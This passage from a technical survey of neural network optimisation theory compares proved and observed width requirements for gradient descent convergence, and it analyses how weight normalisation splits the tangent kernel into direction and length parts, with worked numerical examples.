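More recent experiments measure how much additional width helps once a network is wide enough for a good fit to exist. In *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 8, 16, 32 and 64 units per layer to imitate a network with 8, drawing new Gaussian inputs at every step. Wider networks converged in fewer steps, and the loss surface around their solutions was better conditioned, meaning that its largest and smallest nonzero curvatures differed less. Conditioning also improved with width when they trained networks on 200 examples of California house prices, and on CIFAR-10 with networks too small to fit the data completely.

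Their explanation is that a wider network can represent the same function in more ways. For example, two units can replace one if both have its weight vector and their output weights sum to its output weight. Some of these equivalent solutions are better conditioned than the original. Sareen and colleagues also prove that, in sufficiently wide networks, the probability of starting close to a solution grows with the width. They prove that good solutions exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. Like Safran and Shamir, they compare the width with that of the target network, so their results give no threshold in terms of n.

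Extra width can also make training unstable if the step size stays the same. In *From Sublinear to Linear*, Aich, Aich and Wade (2025) trained networks of several widths on two classes of MNIST digits. At a width of 1,024 and a step size of 0.001, the weights moved a distance of 1.870 and the tangent kernel became much worse conditioned. Halving the step size reduced the distance to 0.158 and restored stable training. One likely reason is that a wider network needs smaller steps when its output is not scaled by 1/√m.

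### Observed widths and proved widths

The table compares these widths for 1,000 examples in 50 dimensions. The theorems' values omit constants and logarithms. Those for the squared loss use λ0 = 0.1, except Nguyen's, which uses its own eigenvalue.

| Source of the width | Units | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter counting | 20 | necessary for almost all targets |
| Experiments of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, extrapolated | about 20 | random inputs and targets |
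| Daniely | 20 | correct signs for random inputs and labels |
| Four units for every 49 inputs | 84 | an exact fit exists for inputs in general position |
| Alternating targets on a line | 998 | necessary for these inputs |
| Munteanu and colleagues, coupled initialisation | 10⁸ | squared loss, any targets |
| Nguyen, LeCun's initialisation | 10¹⁰ | squared loss, any targets |
| Song and Yang, general | 10¹⁶ | squared loss, any targets |
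| Du and colleagues | 10²² | squared loss, any targets |

The coupled bound is about five million times the width that the experiments suggest, and the original bound of Du and colleagues is about 5 × 10²⁰ times that width. The gap arises partly because the theorems cover every data set with the given eigenvalue and every choice of targets, whereas the experiments used random data and targets. Inputs on a line cannot explain the gap, because their λ0 is at most 0.0005 and they need only 998 units for an exact fit. The known lower limits do not settle whether any data set with λ0 = 0.1 needs more than about 1,000 units for gradient descent to succeed.

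Including the constants widens the gap. For 16 inputs in 8 dimensions, parameter counting gives a minimum of two units, while Zhu's computer-checked theorem for tanh requires more than 10¹⁵.

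## How weight normalisation splits the tangent kernel

Weight normalisation does not change which functions a network can represent. It changes the tangent kernel, on which the width theorems depend. Salimans and Kingma, who introduced the method in *Weight Normalization*, write the weight vector of each unit as

w = g v/‖v‖,

and gradient descent trains the vector v and the number g instead of w. A unit with d weights now has d + 1 trainable numbers, one more than it needs, because v and 2v give the same w.

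### The relation to batch normalisation

Suppose that the inputs x to a batch-normalised unit have mean zero and a known covariance matrix S. Then v·x has variance vᵀSv, and after division by the standard deviation and multiplication by a trainable scale g the unit receives g v·x/√(vᵀSv). This is an ordinary unit with the weight vector

w = g v/√(vᵀSv).

Weight normalisation is the case in which S is the identity matrix. Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018), in *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, describe the direction as moving on a sphere under weight normalisation and on an ellipsoid under batch normalisation. For example, if the first of two input coordinates has variance 1 and the second has variance 0.01, then for the same g, batch normalisation makes a weight vector along the second coordinate ten times as long as one along the first, which compensates for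 the smaller inputs. Weight normalisation gives both vectors length g.

If the inputs of the running example point in random directions, S is close to the identity divided by 50, and the two methods differ only by a constant factor in g. In practice the correspondence is looser, because batch normalisation estimates the variance from each batch, and in deeper layers the covariance changes as the earlier layers train.

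### Gradients for direction and length

Let u = v/‖v‖ be the unit vector in the direction of v. Small changes dv and dg change the weight vector by

dw = u dg + (g/‖v‖) (dv − u(u·dv)).

By the chain rule, the gradients of the loss are

∂L/∂g = u·∇_w L,

∇_v L = (g/‖v‖) (∇_w L − u(u·∇_w L)).

So g receives the component of the ordinary gradient along the weight vector, and v receives the perpendicular remainder, multiplied by g/‖v‖.

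Since the gradient for v is perpendicular to v, gradient flow turns v without changing its length: d‖v‖²/dt = −2v·∇_v L = 0. A finite step goes along the tangent and ends slightly outside the sphere. By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖v(s+1)‖² = ‖v(s)‖² + η²‖∇_v L‖²,

where s counts steps. Under gradient descent ‖v‖ can therefore grow but never shrink. A step one tenth as long as v lengthens it by 0.5%. With momentum or Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, the steps are no longer exactly perpendicular to v, but Salimans and Kingma observed the same tendency to grow.

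### The effective step size

The length of v has no effect on the network's output, but it does affect training. A longer v has a smaller gradient, because of the factor g/‖v‖, and the same movement turns it by a smaller angle. Combining the two effects gives, to first order in η,

u(s+1) − u(s) = −(η/‖v‖²) · g · (∇_w L)^⊥,

where ⊥ marks the part perpendicular to v. The direction therefore moves with an effective step size of η/‖v‖². This dependence on the norm appears in van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, for all three kinds of normalisation. For Adam, which divides out the size of the gradient, the effective step size is η/‖v‖. Hoffer, Banner and colleagues (2018), in *Norm matters*, prove the formula for batch normalisation without assuming that the norm stays constant during a step.

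The growth of v makes training less sensitive to the choice of η. Suppose that noise keeps g(∇_w L)^⊥ at a constant length P. Each step then adds η²P²/‖v‖² to ‖v‖², so after s steps, for large s, ‖v‖² is about ηP√(2s). The effective step size η/‖v‖² is then about 1/(P√(2s)), which does not depend on η. Salimans and Kingma did find that weight-normalised networks tolerate a much wider range of learning rates. On CIFAR-10 they trained the weight-normalised network with Adam at a learning rate of 0.003, while 0.0003 worked best for the ordinary one. In the width theorems the gradients shrink geometrically instead of staying constant, so the sum of their squares is finite and v stops growing.

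Hoffer and colleagues tested the role of the effective step size in training an image classifier with batch normalisation. They first trained it with weight decay, which keeps the effective step size up by shrinking all weights slightly at every step. They then trained it without weight decay, but adjusted the learning rate to reproduce the effective step sizes of the first run. Accuracy was similar throughout training in the two runs.

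Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) find much the same in language models. In *Your LR Schedule May Not Be Principled*, they compare weight decay with a method that rescales each block of weights to a fixed norm after every step. They call this method weight-normalised training, but it has no separate g and v. The two methods produce different loss curves under the same learning rates. When they matched the ratio of learning rate to weight norm, η/‖w‖, for each block at every step, the curves nearly coincided, and in one version the final losses differed by less than 0.0002. This is the relevant ratio, as with Adam, because the size of their optimiser's updates does not depend on the scale of the gradient.

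Hägele, Hernández-Cano and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors*, keep separate trainable lengths but hold the direction on a sphere of fixed radius, so that its norm cannot drift. The lengths have their own learning rate. On large language models, this method reached the same loss as AdamW, a standard optimiser with weight decay, using about half the compute. These experiments concern training speed and provide little evidence about the width needed.

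### The direction kernel and the length kernel

Dukler and colleagues apply weight normalisation to the two-layer ReLU network,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_k σ(g_k v_k·x/‖v_k‖).

They train every v_k and g_k and leave the random signs a_k fixed. Each coordinate of v_k starts as a normal random number with standard deviation α, and the length starts at

g_k = ‖v_k‖/α.

With this choice the initial weight vector is w_k = v_k/α, whose coordinates are standard normal for every α. The network therefore starts with the same distribution of outputs and residuals as the un-normalised network of Du and colleagues. α affects only the length of v_k, and hence how fast its direction turns.

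Salimans and Kingma choose g differently. They draw the coordinates of v with standard deviation 0.05 and set g so that each unit's input has variance 1 on an initial batch of data. For random directions in the running example, g is then about √50 and ‖v‖ is about 0.05√50, which corresponds to α = 0.05.

To find the tangent kernel, write u_k for the direction of v_k, and x^⊥k for the part of the input x perpendicular to it. If unit k is active on x, the gradients of the output are

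∇f(x) with respect to v_k = (a_k/√m) (g_k/‖v_k‖) x^⊥k,

∂f(x)/∂g_k = (a_k/√m) u_k·x.

Both are zero if the unit is inactive. Taking inner products for each pair of inputs and adding over all the parameters gives

dr/dt = −(V/α² + G) r,

where r is the residual. The direction kernel V comes from training the v_k, and the length kernel G from training the g_k:

V_ij = (1/m) Σ (αg_k/‖v_k‖)² (x_i^⊥k · x_j^⊥k), over the units active on both inputs,

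G_ij = (1/m) Σ σ(u_k·x_i) σ(u_k·x_j), over all units.

At the start αg_k/‖v_k‖ equals 1, so neither V(0) nor G(0) depends on α.

The two kernels add up to the un-normalised one. For any unit, the inner product x_i·x_j is the product of the two components along u_k plus the inner product of the two perpendicular parts. If the unit is active on both inputs, the first term is its contribution to G and the second its contribution to V. Averaging over the units gives

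V(0) + G(0) = H(0),

where H is the tangent kernel of the un-normalised network.

With α = 1, training therefore starts with the un-normalised dynamics but does not follow them exactly afterwards. Under gradient flow ‖v_k‖ is constant, so αg_k/‖v_k‖ equals g_k(t)/g_k(0). A unit that has become 10% longer responds to the perpendicular gradient 21% more strongly than it would without normalisation. In a wide network the lengths barely change, so the two kinds of training stay close.

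For ReLU, training the length g_k is much like training an output weight. As long as g_k is positive, σ(g_k u_k·x) equals g_k σ(u_k·x), so g_k multiplies the output of a hidden unit whose weight vector has length one. Dukler and colleagues cite this equivalence as their reason for leaving the a_k fixed. G therefore also resembles the part of the kernel that Nguyen's proof uses, which comes from the output weights.

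If a length reaches zero, the gradient for its direction vanishes. Wu, Dobriban and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization and Convergence for Weight Normalization*, study this problem in linear regression with a single weight-normalised vector. The ordinary loss is convex, but the loss as a function of g and v has additional stationary points, all at g = 0, where training can stop without fitting the data. Gradient flow avoids them if the initial loss is below the loss of a model that always predicts zero. While g stays away from zero, the loss falls geometrically at a rate that depends on whichever changes more slowly, the vector's direction or its length. In the wide ReLU network of the running example, each g_k starts near 7 and hardly changes, so the problem does not arise.

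### One neuron and two inputs

A single unit with output sign +1 shows the split in numbers. Let its initial weight vector be w = (2, 0), and take two inputs of length one, at 30 degrees on either side of it:

x₁ = (0.866, 0.5) and x₂ = (0.866, −0.5).

The unit is active on both inputs. Each input has a component of 0.866 along the weight vector, and their perpendicular components are 0.5 and −0.5. Every entry of G is therefore 0.866² = 0.75, while V has 0.25 on the diagonal and −0.25 off it. G + V has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. These are the inner products of the inputs, so the sum equals H.

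| | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | (0.2, 0) | (2, 0) | (20, 0) |
| g | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Output on each input | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| V/α², diagonal and off-diagonal | 25, −25 | 0.25, −0.25 | 0.0025, −0.0025 |
| G, every entry | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| V/α² + G, diagonal and off-diagonal | 25.75, −24.25 | 1, 0.5 | 0.7525, 0.7475 |
| Eigenvalue for the average error | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
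| Eigenvalue for the difference | 50 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

Lengthening the weight vector raises both outputs equally, so G corrects only the average of the two errors. Rotating the vector raises one output and lowers the other, so V corrects only the difference between the errors. The rate at which V corrects this difference is proportional to 1/α², while the rate for the average doesn't depend on α.

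Suppose the output on x₁ is too high by 1 and the output on x₂ is too low by 1. One step of gradient descent with η = 0.01 turns the weight vector by 27 degrees for α = 0.1, by 0.3 degrees for α = 1, and by 0.003 degrees for α = 10. For α = 0.1, the step also lengthens v by 12%.

With finite steps, a smaller α is not always better. With a fixed kernel, gradient descent is stable only if η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, so α = 0.1 requires a step size below 0.04. The number of steps then depends on the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, which is 33 for α = 0.1, 3 for α = 1 and 300 for α = 10. At α = 0.58 the two eigenvalues are equal, and both errors shrink at the same rate. The eigenvalues can be made equal here because the inputs lie symmetrically around the weight vector. In general, V and G have different eigenvectors, and no α can make all the eigenvalues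 equal.

### The sizes of V and G

In a very wide network, V and G approach fixed averages, whose smallest eigenvalues are λ_V and μ0. Dukler and colleagues prove that both are positive if no two inputs are parallel. (They write λ0 for λ_V, but here λ0 is the smallest eigenvalue for the un-normalised network.) The argument for V is the same as for H. For G, a unit's output has a kink rather than a jump where the unit switches, and the outputs on the other inputs cannot reproduce that kink. The averages add up to the un-normalised kernel, so λ0 is at least λ_V + μ0.

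In high dimensions, G has much smaller diagonal entries than V. A random direction in 50 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given input, so little of the input lies along it. For an input of length one, the average diagonal entry of G is 1/(2d), or 0.01 in the running example, which leaves 0.49 for V. Dukler and colleagues describe the whole kernel as dominated by V when α < 1 and by G when α > 1, and their two proofs rely on those kernels. Measured by the diagonal entries, however, V/α² stays larger than G in this example until α reaches 7.

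The smallest eigenvalue differs even more. The infinite-width G is the matrix of average products of ReLU outputs from Nguyen's proof, divided by d because a standard normal weight vector has a mean squared length of d. With λ\* at about 0.011, μ0 is about 0.0002, whereas λ0 is 0.1, nearly all of it from V. This matters for any width bound that contains μ0.

### The split as a change of geometry

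By the chain rule, training v and g with gradient flow moves the actual weight vector according to

dw/dt = −N ∇_w L, with N = (g/‖v‖)² (I − uuᵀ) + uuᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. At the start (g/‖v‖)² is 1/α², so N multiplies the perpendicular part of the gradient by 1/α² and leaves the parallel part unchanged. If J is the Jacobian for the ordinary weights, the tangent kernel changes from JJᵀ to JNJᵀ, where N now has one such block for each unit.

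Dukler and colleagues interpret this as a change in the geometry of the weight space. Gradient descent follows the direction in which the loss falls fastest per unit of distance, so that direction depends on how one measures distance. Ordinary gradient descent measures distance the same way for all movements of w. Under weight normalisation with α = 0.1, turning w counts as a tenth of the ordinary distance, while lengthening it counts in full, so training turns the weights more readily.

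Natural gradient descent also changes the geometry, but it measures distance by how much the network's predictions change. It replaces N with the generalised inverse of JᵀJ, which turns the kernel into the identity matrix, so the convergence rate proved by Zhang and colleagues does not depend on λ0. The N of weight normalisation contains no information about the inputs, and at the start it has only one adjustable number, α, while the kernel has n eigenvalues. Weight normalisation therefore shares the form of the natural gradient update but not its guarantee.

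Salimans and Kingma had proposed a different link to the natural gradient, based on noise. They observed that the gradients from different batches often vary most along w. Removing that component from the gradient for v makes the remaining variation more even across directions, which is also the aim of natural gradient methods. Their observation is an empirical one about trained networks, and the kernel argument does not depend on it.

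Dukler and colleagues use their interpretation to derive a proposition that, for a wide enough network, some α gives convergence at least as fast as un-normalised training. Most of this follows from the identity for α = 1. Since the kernel at α = 1 matches the un-normalised kernel, the best choice of α cannot be worse. In the published abstract, they claim faster convergence only "in some settings".

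In the running example with random directions, the possible gain is negligible. If X is the matrix of inputs, the largest eigenvalue of H is about ‖X‖²/4, or 7.5, which is about 75 times λ0. The corresponding ratio for V is almost the same, so a small α gains nothing once the step size is adjusted. The largest eigenvalue of G is about 3, some 14,000 times μ0, so a very large α makes finite-step training much slower.

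## The width bounds under weight normalisation and where the saving comes from

Under weight normalisation the residual r obeys dr/dt = −(V/α² + G) r, where V is the direction kernel and G is the length kernel. Neither kernel has negative eigenvalues, so the smallest eigenvalue of the sum is at least as large as that of either term. Dukler and colleagues base one convergence theorem on each kernel, showing that the smallest eigenvalue stays positive throughout training for V when α ≤ 1 and for G when α ≥ 1.

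### The two theorems

Both theorems concern the two-layer ReLU network with trainable directions v_k, trainable lengths g_k and fixed random output signs, trained on the squared loss. The inputs have length one and at least 50 coordinates, no two are parallel, and the targets are bounded. As before, λ_V and μ0 are the smallest eigenvalues of the infinite-width V and G.

For α ≤ 1, a sufficient width is

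m ≥ C n⁴ log(n/δ)/λ_V⁴.

With probability at least 1−δ, each step of gradient descent then multiplies the squared residual by at most 1 − ηλ_V/(2α²), provided the step size η is at most of order α²/‖V‖.

For α ≥ 1, a sufficient width is

m ≥ C · max( n⁴ log(n/δ)/(α⁴μ0⁴), n² log(n/δ)/μ0² ),

and each step multiplies the squared residual by at most 1 − ημ0/2. The step size may be of order 1/‖V/α² + G‖.

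The first term in the maximum falls as α grows, and it equals the second at α = √(n/μ0). For α at or above this value, the required width is of order n²/μ0², up to the logarithmic factor. Dukler and colleagues compare this with Du and colleagues' bound of n⁶/λ0⁴ and conclude that weight normalisation "significantly reduces the amount of over-parametrization needed".

In the running example λ_V is close to λ0 = 0.1, and μ0 is about 0.00022. The table omits constants and logarithms.

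| α | Required width |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 4 × 10²² |
| 100 | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1,000 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| 2,100 or more | 2 × 10¹³ |

Increasing α lowers the required width below 10¹⁶ only once α exceeds λ_V/μ0, which is about 450. Salimans and Kingma's proposed initialisation corresponds to α = 0.05 in this example, about 40,000 times smaller than the value that gives the lowest width. So only the n⁴ bound applies at the usual scale.

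### Why α cancels in one theorem and not in the other

As with un-normalised networks, the proofs compare how far the parameters can move during training with how far they would have to move to change the kernel too much. If the smallest eigenvalue of V/α² + G stays above ω/2, the residual decays like e^(−ωt/2), so training effectively lasts for a time of order 1/ω.

The gradient for v_k contains the factor g_k/‖v_k‖, which starts at 1/α and stays below 2/α as long as g_k does not double. The speed of v_k is therefore at most 2√n‖r‖/(α√m), and integrating it over time gives

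‖v_k(t) − v_k(0)‖ ≤ 4√n ‖r(0)‖ / (αω√m).

The gradient for g_k does not contain α. The same calculation bounds the change in g_k by order √n‖r(0)‖/(ω√m).

The allowed movement of v_k is proportional to α. Since v_k·x_i starts with a standard deviation of α, a movement of R can switch only about a fraction R/α of the units. It also turns each direction by an angle proportional to R/α, and V, unlike the un-normalised kernel, depends on the directions even when no unit switches. Each entry of V therefore changes by order R/α, and the whole matrix changes in norm by order nR/α. This change stays below a fraction of λ_V if R is at most of order αλ_V/n. The corresponding limit for G is αμ0/n.

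The table puts these pieces together, with ‖r(0)‖ of order √n and without constants or logarithms.

| | α ≤ 1, using V | α ≥ 1, using G |
|---|---|---|
| Decay rate ω | λ_V/α² | μ0 |
| Movement of v_k | αn/(λ_V√m) | n/(αμ0√m) |
| Allowed movement of v_k | αλ_V/n | αμ0/n |
| Change in g_k | α²n/(λ_V√m) | n/(μ0√m) |
| Allowed change in g_k | λ_V/n | a constant |
| Required width | n⁴/λ_V⁴ | larger of n⁴/(α⁴μ0⁴) and n²/μ0² |

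When α ≤ 1, both the movement of v_k and the limit on that movement are proportional to α, so α cancels. The directions turn at a speed proportional to 1/α², but the training time is proportional to α². When α ≥ 1, the proof uses the lengths to set the training time, which is about 1/μ0 for every α. The directions still turn at a speed proportional to 1/α², so the total angle shrinks by that factor. The movement depends on the width only through √m, so solving for m squares the 1/α² and gives α⁻⁴.

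The theorem based on V stops at α = 1 because of the lengths g_k. V contains the factor (αg_k/‖v_k‖)², so the proof requires g_k to change by at most order λ_V/n. The bound on its actual change grows like α², which doesn't raise the required width when α ≤ 1 but would raise it to α⁴n⁴/λ_V⁴ for larger α. This width is still far smaller than the published bound when α is only slightly above 1. At α = 1.1 in the running example, it is about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ units, whereas the published bound, which is based on G, gives 3 × 10²⁶. The large jump just above α = 1 therefore comes from switching proofs, not from a sudden change in training.

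G does not depend on the lengths at all, so in the theorem for α ≥ 1 they may change by a constant amount. This requires a width of order n²/μ0², the same as the concentration condition for G. (The printed proof for finite steps asks for a much smaller change, of order μ0/n, which the stated width does not guarantee when α is large. As a remark in the proof for gradient flow points out, a constant is enough.)

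### Short weight vectors and finite steps

The bounds require a minimum input dimension because some weight vectors may start out unusually short. The same movement turns a short vector through a larger angle than a long one, so the bounds contain a factor (m/δ)^(1/d), which comes from the shortest of the m vectors. For d = 50, m = 10¹⁶ and δ = 0.01, this factor is about 2.3. A typical v_k in 50 dimensions has length about 7α, and the shortest of 10¹⁶ such vectors would probably have length about 2α. The theorems still hold in lower dimensions, but with a larger power of the other quantities.

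For finite steps, Dukler and colleagues split the change in each prediction into four parts. Changing the lengths g_k contributes exactly −ηGr. Changing the directions of units that cannot switch contributes −(η/α²)Vr, apart from a correction for the units left out. The units that might switch contribute an error, which the proof bounds by counting those units, as Du and colleagues do.

The fourth part is specific to weight normalisation. Each step lengthens v_k by an amount of order η², which slightly lowers the unit's output because the network divides by ‖v_k‖. In total, this changes each prediction by at most order η²n‖r‖²/(α⁴√m). In a wide enough network, the two error terms are small compared with ηω‖r‖, and the squared residual is guaranteed to shrink by the factor 1 − ηω/2 whenever η ≤ 1/(3‖V/α² + G‖).

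### Convergence speed

For α ≤ 1, a smaller α raises the guaranteed decay rate λ_V/α² but lowers the allowed step size by the same factor, so it saves no steps. With the constant from the proof, reducing the squared residual by a factor of e takes about 6‖V‖/λ_V steps, or 450 in the running example. For very large α, it takes about 6‖G‖/μ0 steps, or more than 80,000.

The 450 steps are far fewer than the 10⁸ that Du and colleagues and Song and Yang guarantee. But Oymak and Soltanolkotabi guarantee on the order of ‖X‖²/λ0 steps, or 300, without normalisation. The 450-step and 300-step results both allow a step size that depends on the actual norm of the kernel, whereas the older proofs use a cruder bound.

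Dukler and colleagues show that some α gives convergence at least as fast as un-normalised training if the width is at least of order n⁴ log(n/δ)/min(λ_V, μ0)⁴. In the running example this is 4 × 10²⁶ units, more than Du and colleagues' original theorem requires.

The table uses two inputs at an angle of 10 degrees to show when changing α actually speeds up training. It gives the ratio of the kernel's largest eigenvalue to its smallest for infinitely wide networks, which determines the number of steps. The values follow from the definitions of V and G.

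| Input dimension | α close to 0 | α = 1 | Very large α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 28 | 136 |
| 50 | 27 | 28 | 136 |

A small α nearly halves the number of steps in two dimensions but reduces it by only about 2% in 50 dimensions, the lowest dimension the theorems cover without an extra factor. The saving shrinks because G makes up only 1/d of the diagonal of the un-normalised kernel, so removing its influence changes little when d is large. A very large α makes training about five times slower in both cases.

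### The fall from n⁶ to n⁴

The bound for α ≤ 1 improves on n⁶ by using the same kind of sharper estimates that Song and Yang had already used in 2019 to prove a width of order n⁴/λ0⁴ for un-normalised networks. None of these estimates depends on dividing v by its length.

Dukler and colleagues credit this part of the reduction to a more careful analysis, but they measure their improvement against Du and colleagues, not Song and Yang.

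When α ≤ 1, normalisation does not reduce the width below Song and Yang's bound. Because λ0 is at least λ_V + μ0, n⁴/λ_V⁴ is larger than n⁴/λ0⁴ for every data set, though only slightly in the running example. The constant is also larger. Even without the factor for short weight vectors, the radii in the gradient flow proof give a drift condition of about 147,000 · n³‖r(0)‖²/λ_V⁴, compared with 576 · n³‖r(0)‖²/λ0⁴ in the un-normalised calculation. Part of the difference arises because V can change in more ways, as directions turn and lengths grow.

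### The input dimension hidden in μ0

For large α, the bound n²/μ0² has the same form as the n²/λ0² bound that Munteanu and colleagues later proved for un-normalised networks with coupled initialisation and no 1/√m factor. But μ0 is much smaller than λ0, which follows directly from the definition of G.

Every diagonal entry of the infinite-width G is 1/(2d), because the squared component of an input along a random direction averages 1/d and the ReLU removes half of it. The smallest eigenvalue of a matrix cannot exceed the average of its diagonal entries, so

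μ0 ≤ 1/(2d), and n²/μ0² ≥ 4d²n².

This is calculated from the paper's definitions, and Dukler and colleagues do not state it. In the running example, the bound is therefore at least 10¹⁰ units for any inputs. With the actual value of μ0, the bound is 2 × 10¹³ units, about 200,000 times the coupled bound of 10⁸.

The factor d² is avoidable, because it comes from a loose step in the concentration argument. Dukler and colleagues apply Hoeffding's inequality to the entries of G(0), using only the fact that each unit's contribution lies between −1 and 1. A typical contribution σ(u_k·x_i)σ(u_k·x_j) is only of order 1/d. A version of Bernstein's inequality that takes this into account shows that each entry differs from its average by order 1/(d√m), up to logarithms, which lowers the concentration condition to

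m ≥ C n²/(d²μ0²).

The condition on the lengths improves by the same factor. The gradient for g_k contains σ(u_k·x_i), which is of order 1/√d, so each length changes √d times less than the published bound allows for. The lengths also start near √d, so each can change by order √d before reaching zero. Together, these two factors of √d reduce the required width by a factor of d². If α is large enough to keep the directions almost fixed, the condition on the lengths is the only one that matters.

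The product dμ0 equals λ\*, the eigenvalue in Nguyen's bound for un-normalised ReLU networks. The sharper requirement is therefore n²/λ\*², up to logarithms, which is Nguyen's bound for a two-layer network with LeCun's initialisation. In the running example, it is about 10¹⁰ units. Tighter concentration removes the d², but the requirement is still a hundred times the coupled bound because λ\* is about 0.011, while λ0 is 0.1.

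### Large α leaves only the lengths to train

The bound matches Nguyen's because the two results rely on equivalent parameters. His proof relies on the output weights, and for large α the weight-normalised network relies on its lengths, which Dukler and colleagues treat as equivalent to output weights.

In the running example, with α = 2,100 and the corresponding width of 2 × 10¹³, the movement bounds (ignoring constants) allow each length g_k to change by about 1 from a starting value near 7, but each direction to turn by only about 3 × 10⁻⁸ radians. The vector v_k moves by at most about 5 × 10⁻⁴, spread over 50 coordinates with a typical size of 2,100. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size are 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ apart, so rounding would erase most updates to the directions.

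If the directions u_k stay fixed and the lengths stay positive, the network is

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_k g_k σ(u_k·x),

which is linear in the lengths. Fitting it with the squared loss is ordinary linear regression on m random functions of the input. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) describes this random feature model as a two-layer network that trains only its second layer. The length kernel plays the corresponding role here: in their analysis of two-layer networks, Chizat and colleagues identify the kernel of the output weights as the one that researchers traditionally used to link such networks to random features.

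This interpretation is also a calculation from the paper's definitions. It explains why the drift condition disappears as α grows, because the kernel of a linear model never changes. It also means that the bound n²/μ0² applies where training is almost convex. The kernel there hardly changes as a result of hidden units switching, which is the main difficulty the width theorems address.

All lazy training keeps the hidden units almost fixed, including the training that the coupled bound covers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a lazily trained network still uses fixed features, but that its tangent kernel can be richer than that of a pure random feature model because it includes the gradients for the hidden weights. Each hidden unit has d adjustable numbers in the un-normalised network, but under weight normalisation with very large α, only its length is effectively adjustable.

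This difference affects the smallest width at which such a proof could work. *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (2024) notes that the rank of a kernel built from finitely many random features is at most the number of features. G(0) can therefore be positive definite only if the network has at least n units, or 1,000 in the running example. Each unit can add about d to the rank of the direction kernel, so about 20 units could be enough to make that kernel positive definite.

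If an un-normalised network starts from weights s times larger than usual and its output starts at zero, the required width falls like 1/s² and λ0 stays the same. Under weight normalisation, the initial output does not depend on α, so the network does not need coupled units to keep it small. The required width falls faster, like 1/α⁴, because a larger α both slows v_k down and lets it move further. But a larger α also shrinks the directions' contribution to the kernel, until the proof can rely only on the much smaller eigenvalue μ0.

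### Normalised and un-normalised networks on equal terms

For a fair comparison, both kinds of network should have the same initialisation and output scale. Suppose a weight-normalised network with α ≤ 1 also has coupled initialisation and an output multiplier κ. As in the un-normalised network, the multiplier divides the bound on the movement of v_k by κ and leaves the allowed movement, αλ_V/n, unchanged. The drift condition is therefore

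m ≥ C n⁴/(κ²λ_V⁴),

and κ = √m gives n²/λ_V². The lengths meet their own condition at the same width, and concentration of V also requires order n²/λ_V². This calculation is not a published theorem, but it follows the same steps as the un-normalised one.

The table compares the bounds without constants or logarithms. "Very large α" means large enough to keep the directions almost still.

| Network | Initialisation | Required width | Running example | Status |
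|---|---|---|---|---|
| Un-normalised | standard | n⁴/λ0⁴ | 10¹⁶ | theorem |
| Weight-normalised | α ≤ 1 | n⁴/λ_V⁴ | 10¹⁶ | theorem |
| Weight-normalised | α ≥ √(n/μ0) | n²/μ0² | 2 × 10¹³ | theorem |
| Weight-normalised | very large α | n²/λ\*² | 10¹⁰ | calculation |
| Un-normalised | LeCun's | n²/λ\*² | 10¹⁰ | theorem |
| Weight-normalised | coupled, κ = √m, α ≤ 1 | n²/λ_V² | 10⁸ | calculation |
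| Un-normalised | coupled, κ = √m | n²/λ0² | 10⁸ | theorem |

Each weight-normalised bound derived with sharp estimates has an un-normalised counterpart of about the same size. The saving comes from better inequalities, from a scale that limits how far the hidden weights turn, or from relying on the output layer, and all three are also available without normalisation. The normalised bounds that rely on the directions are slightly worse than their un-normalised counterparts, because λ_V is always smaller than λ0.

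The table lists only sufficient widths, so it cannot show that normalisation is useless in practice. Showing a real advantage would require a data set on which gradient descent fails at some width without normalisation but succeeds at the same width with weight normalisation. Dukler and colleagues do not prove that such a data set exists, and they report no experiments that vary the width.

The large-α bound was still an improvement in 2020. In the running example, it is about 500 times lower than Song and Yang's general bound, although Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's bound for random inputs was already lower, at 3 × 10¹¹. Munteanu and colleagues proved the coupled bound two years later, and Nguyen's result also came after the large-α bound.

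Earlier convergence proofs for weight normalisation assumed Gaussian inputs and targets produced by another network. Dukler and colleagues describe their theorems as the first general convergence result for two-layer ReLU networks with a normalisation layer. The theorems assume only that the targets are bounded and no two inputs are parallel. They cover gradient descent with finite steps on both the directions and the lengths, and for every positive α, some finite width is enough. *Optimization and Generalization Guarantees for Weight Normalization* (Cisneros-Velarde, Chen and colleagues, 2024) still cites this result as the convergence guarantee for shallow ReLU networks, though its own analysis of deeper networks keeps the lengths fixed.

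## Deeper weight-normalised networks, batch normalisation and layer normalisation

Dukler and colleagues give explicit widths, but only for weight-normalised networks with one hidden layer. Most theorems about deeper networks and other kinds of normalisation instead concern how smooth the loss is, how fast a simpler model trains, or which functions a normalised network can represent.

### Smoothness of deep weight-normalised networks

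Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues study networks with L hidden layers of m units each. If z is the vector of outputs from the layer below, a unit with weight vector W_i outputs

φ(W_i·z / (√m ‖W_i‖)),

where φ is a smooth activation with slope at most one. The network's output is v·z, where z now comes from the last hidden layer and v starts with length one. Training changes v and every W_i. There are no trainable lengths g.

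Their central bound concerns the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to all the weights. A small Hessian means that the network stays close to its linearisation. For inputs of length one and an activation with φ(0) = 0, such as tanh or GELU, the norm of the Hessian is at most

C L³ / (√m · min(ℓ, ℓ²)),

where ℓ is the length of the shortest hidden weight vector. The bound holds for any hidden weights, near the starting point or not, provided v stays within a fixed distance of its start.

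A longer vector turns less for the same movement, so increasing ℓ can substitute for increasing the width. Doubling ℓ lowers the bound as much as quadrupling the width when ℓ is above 1, and as much as multiplying the width by 16 when ℓ is below 1. If φ(0) is not zero, as for softplus, the bound has an extra term of order L⁵ that does not shrink as the width grows.

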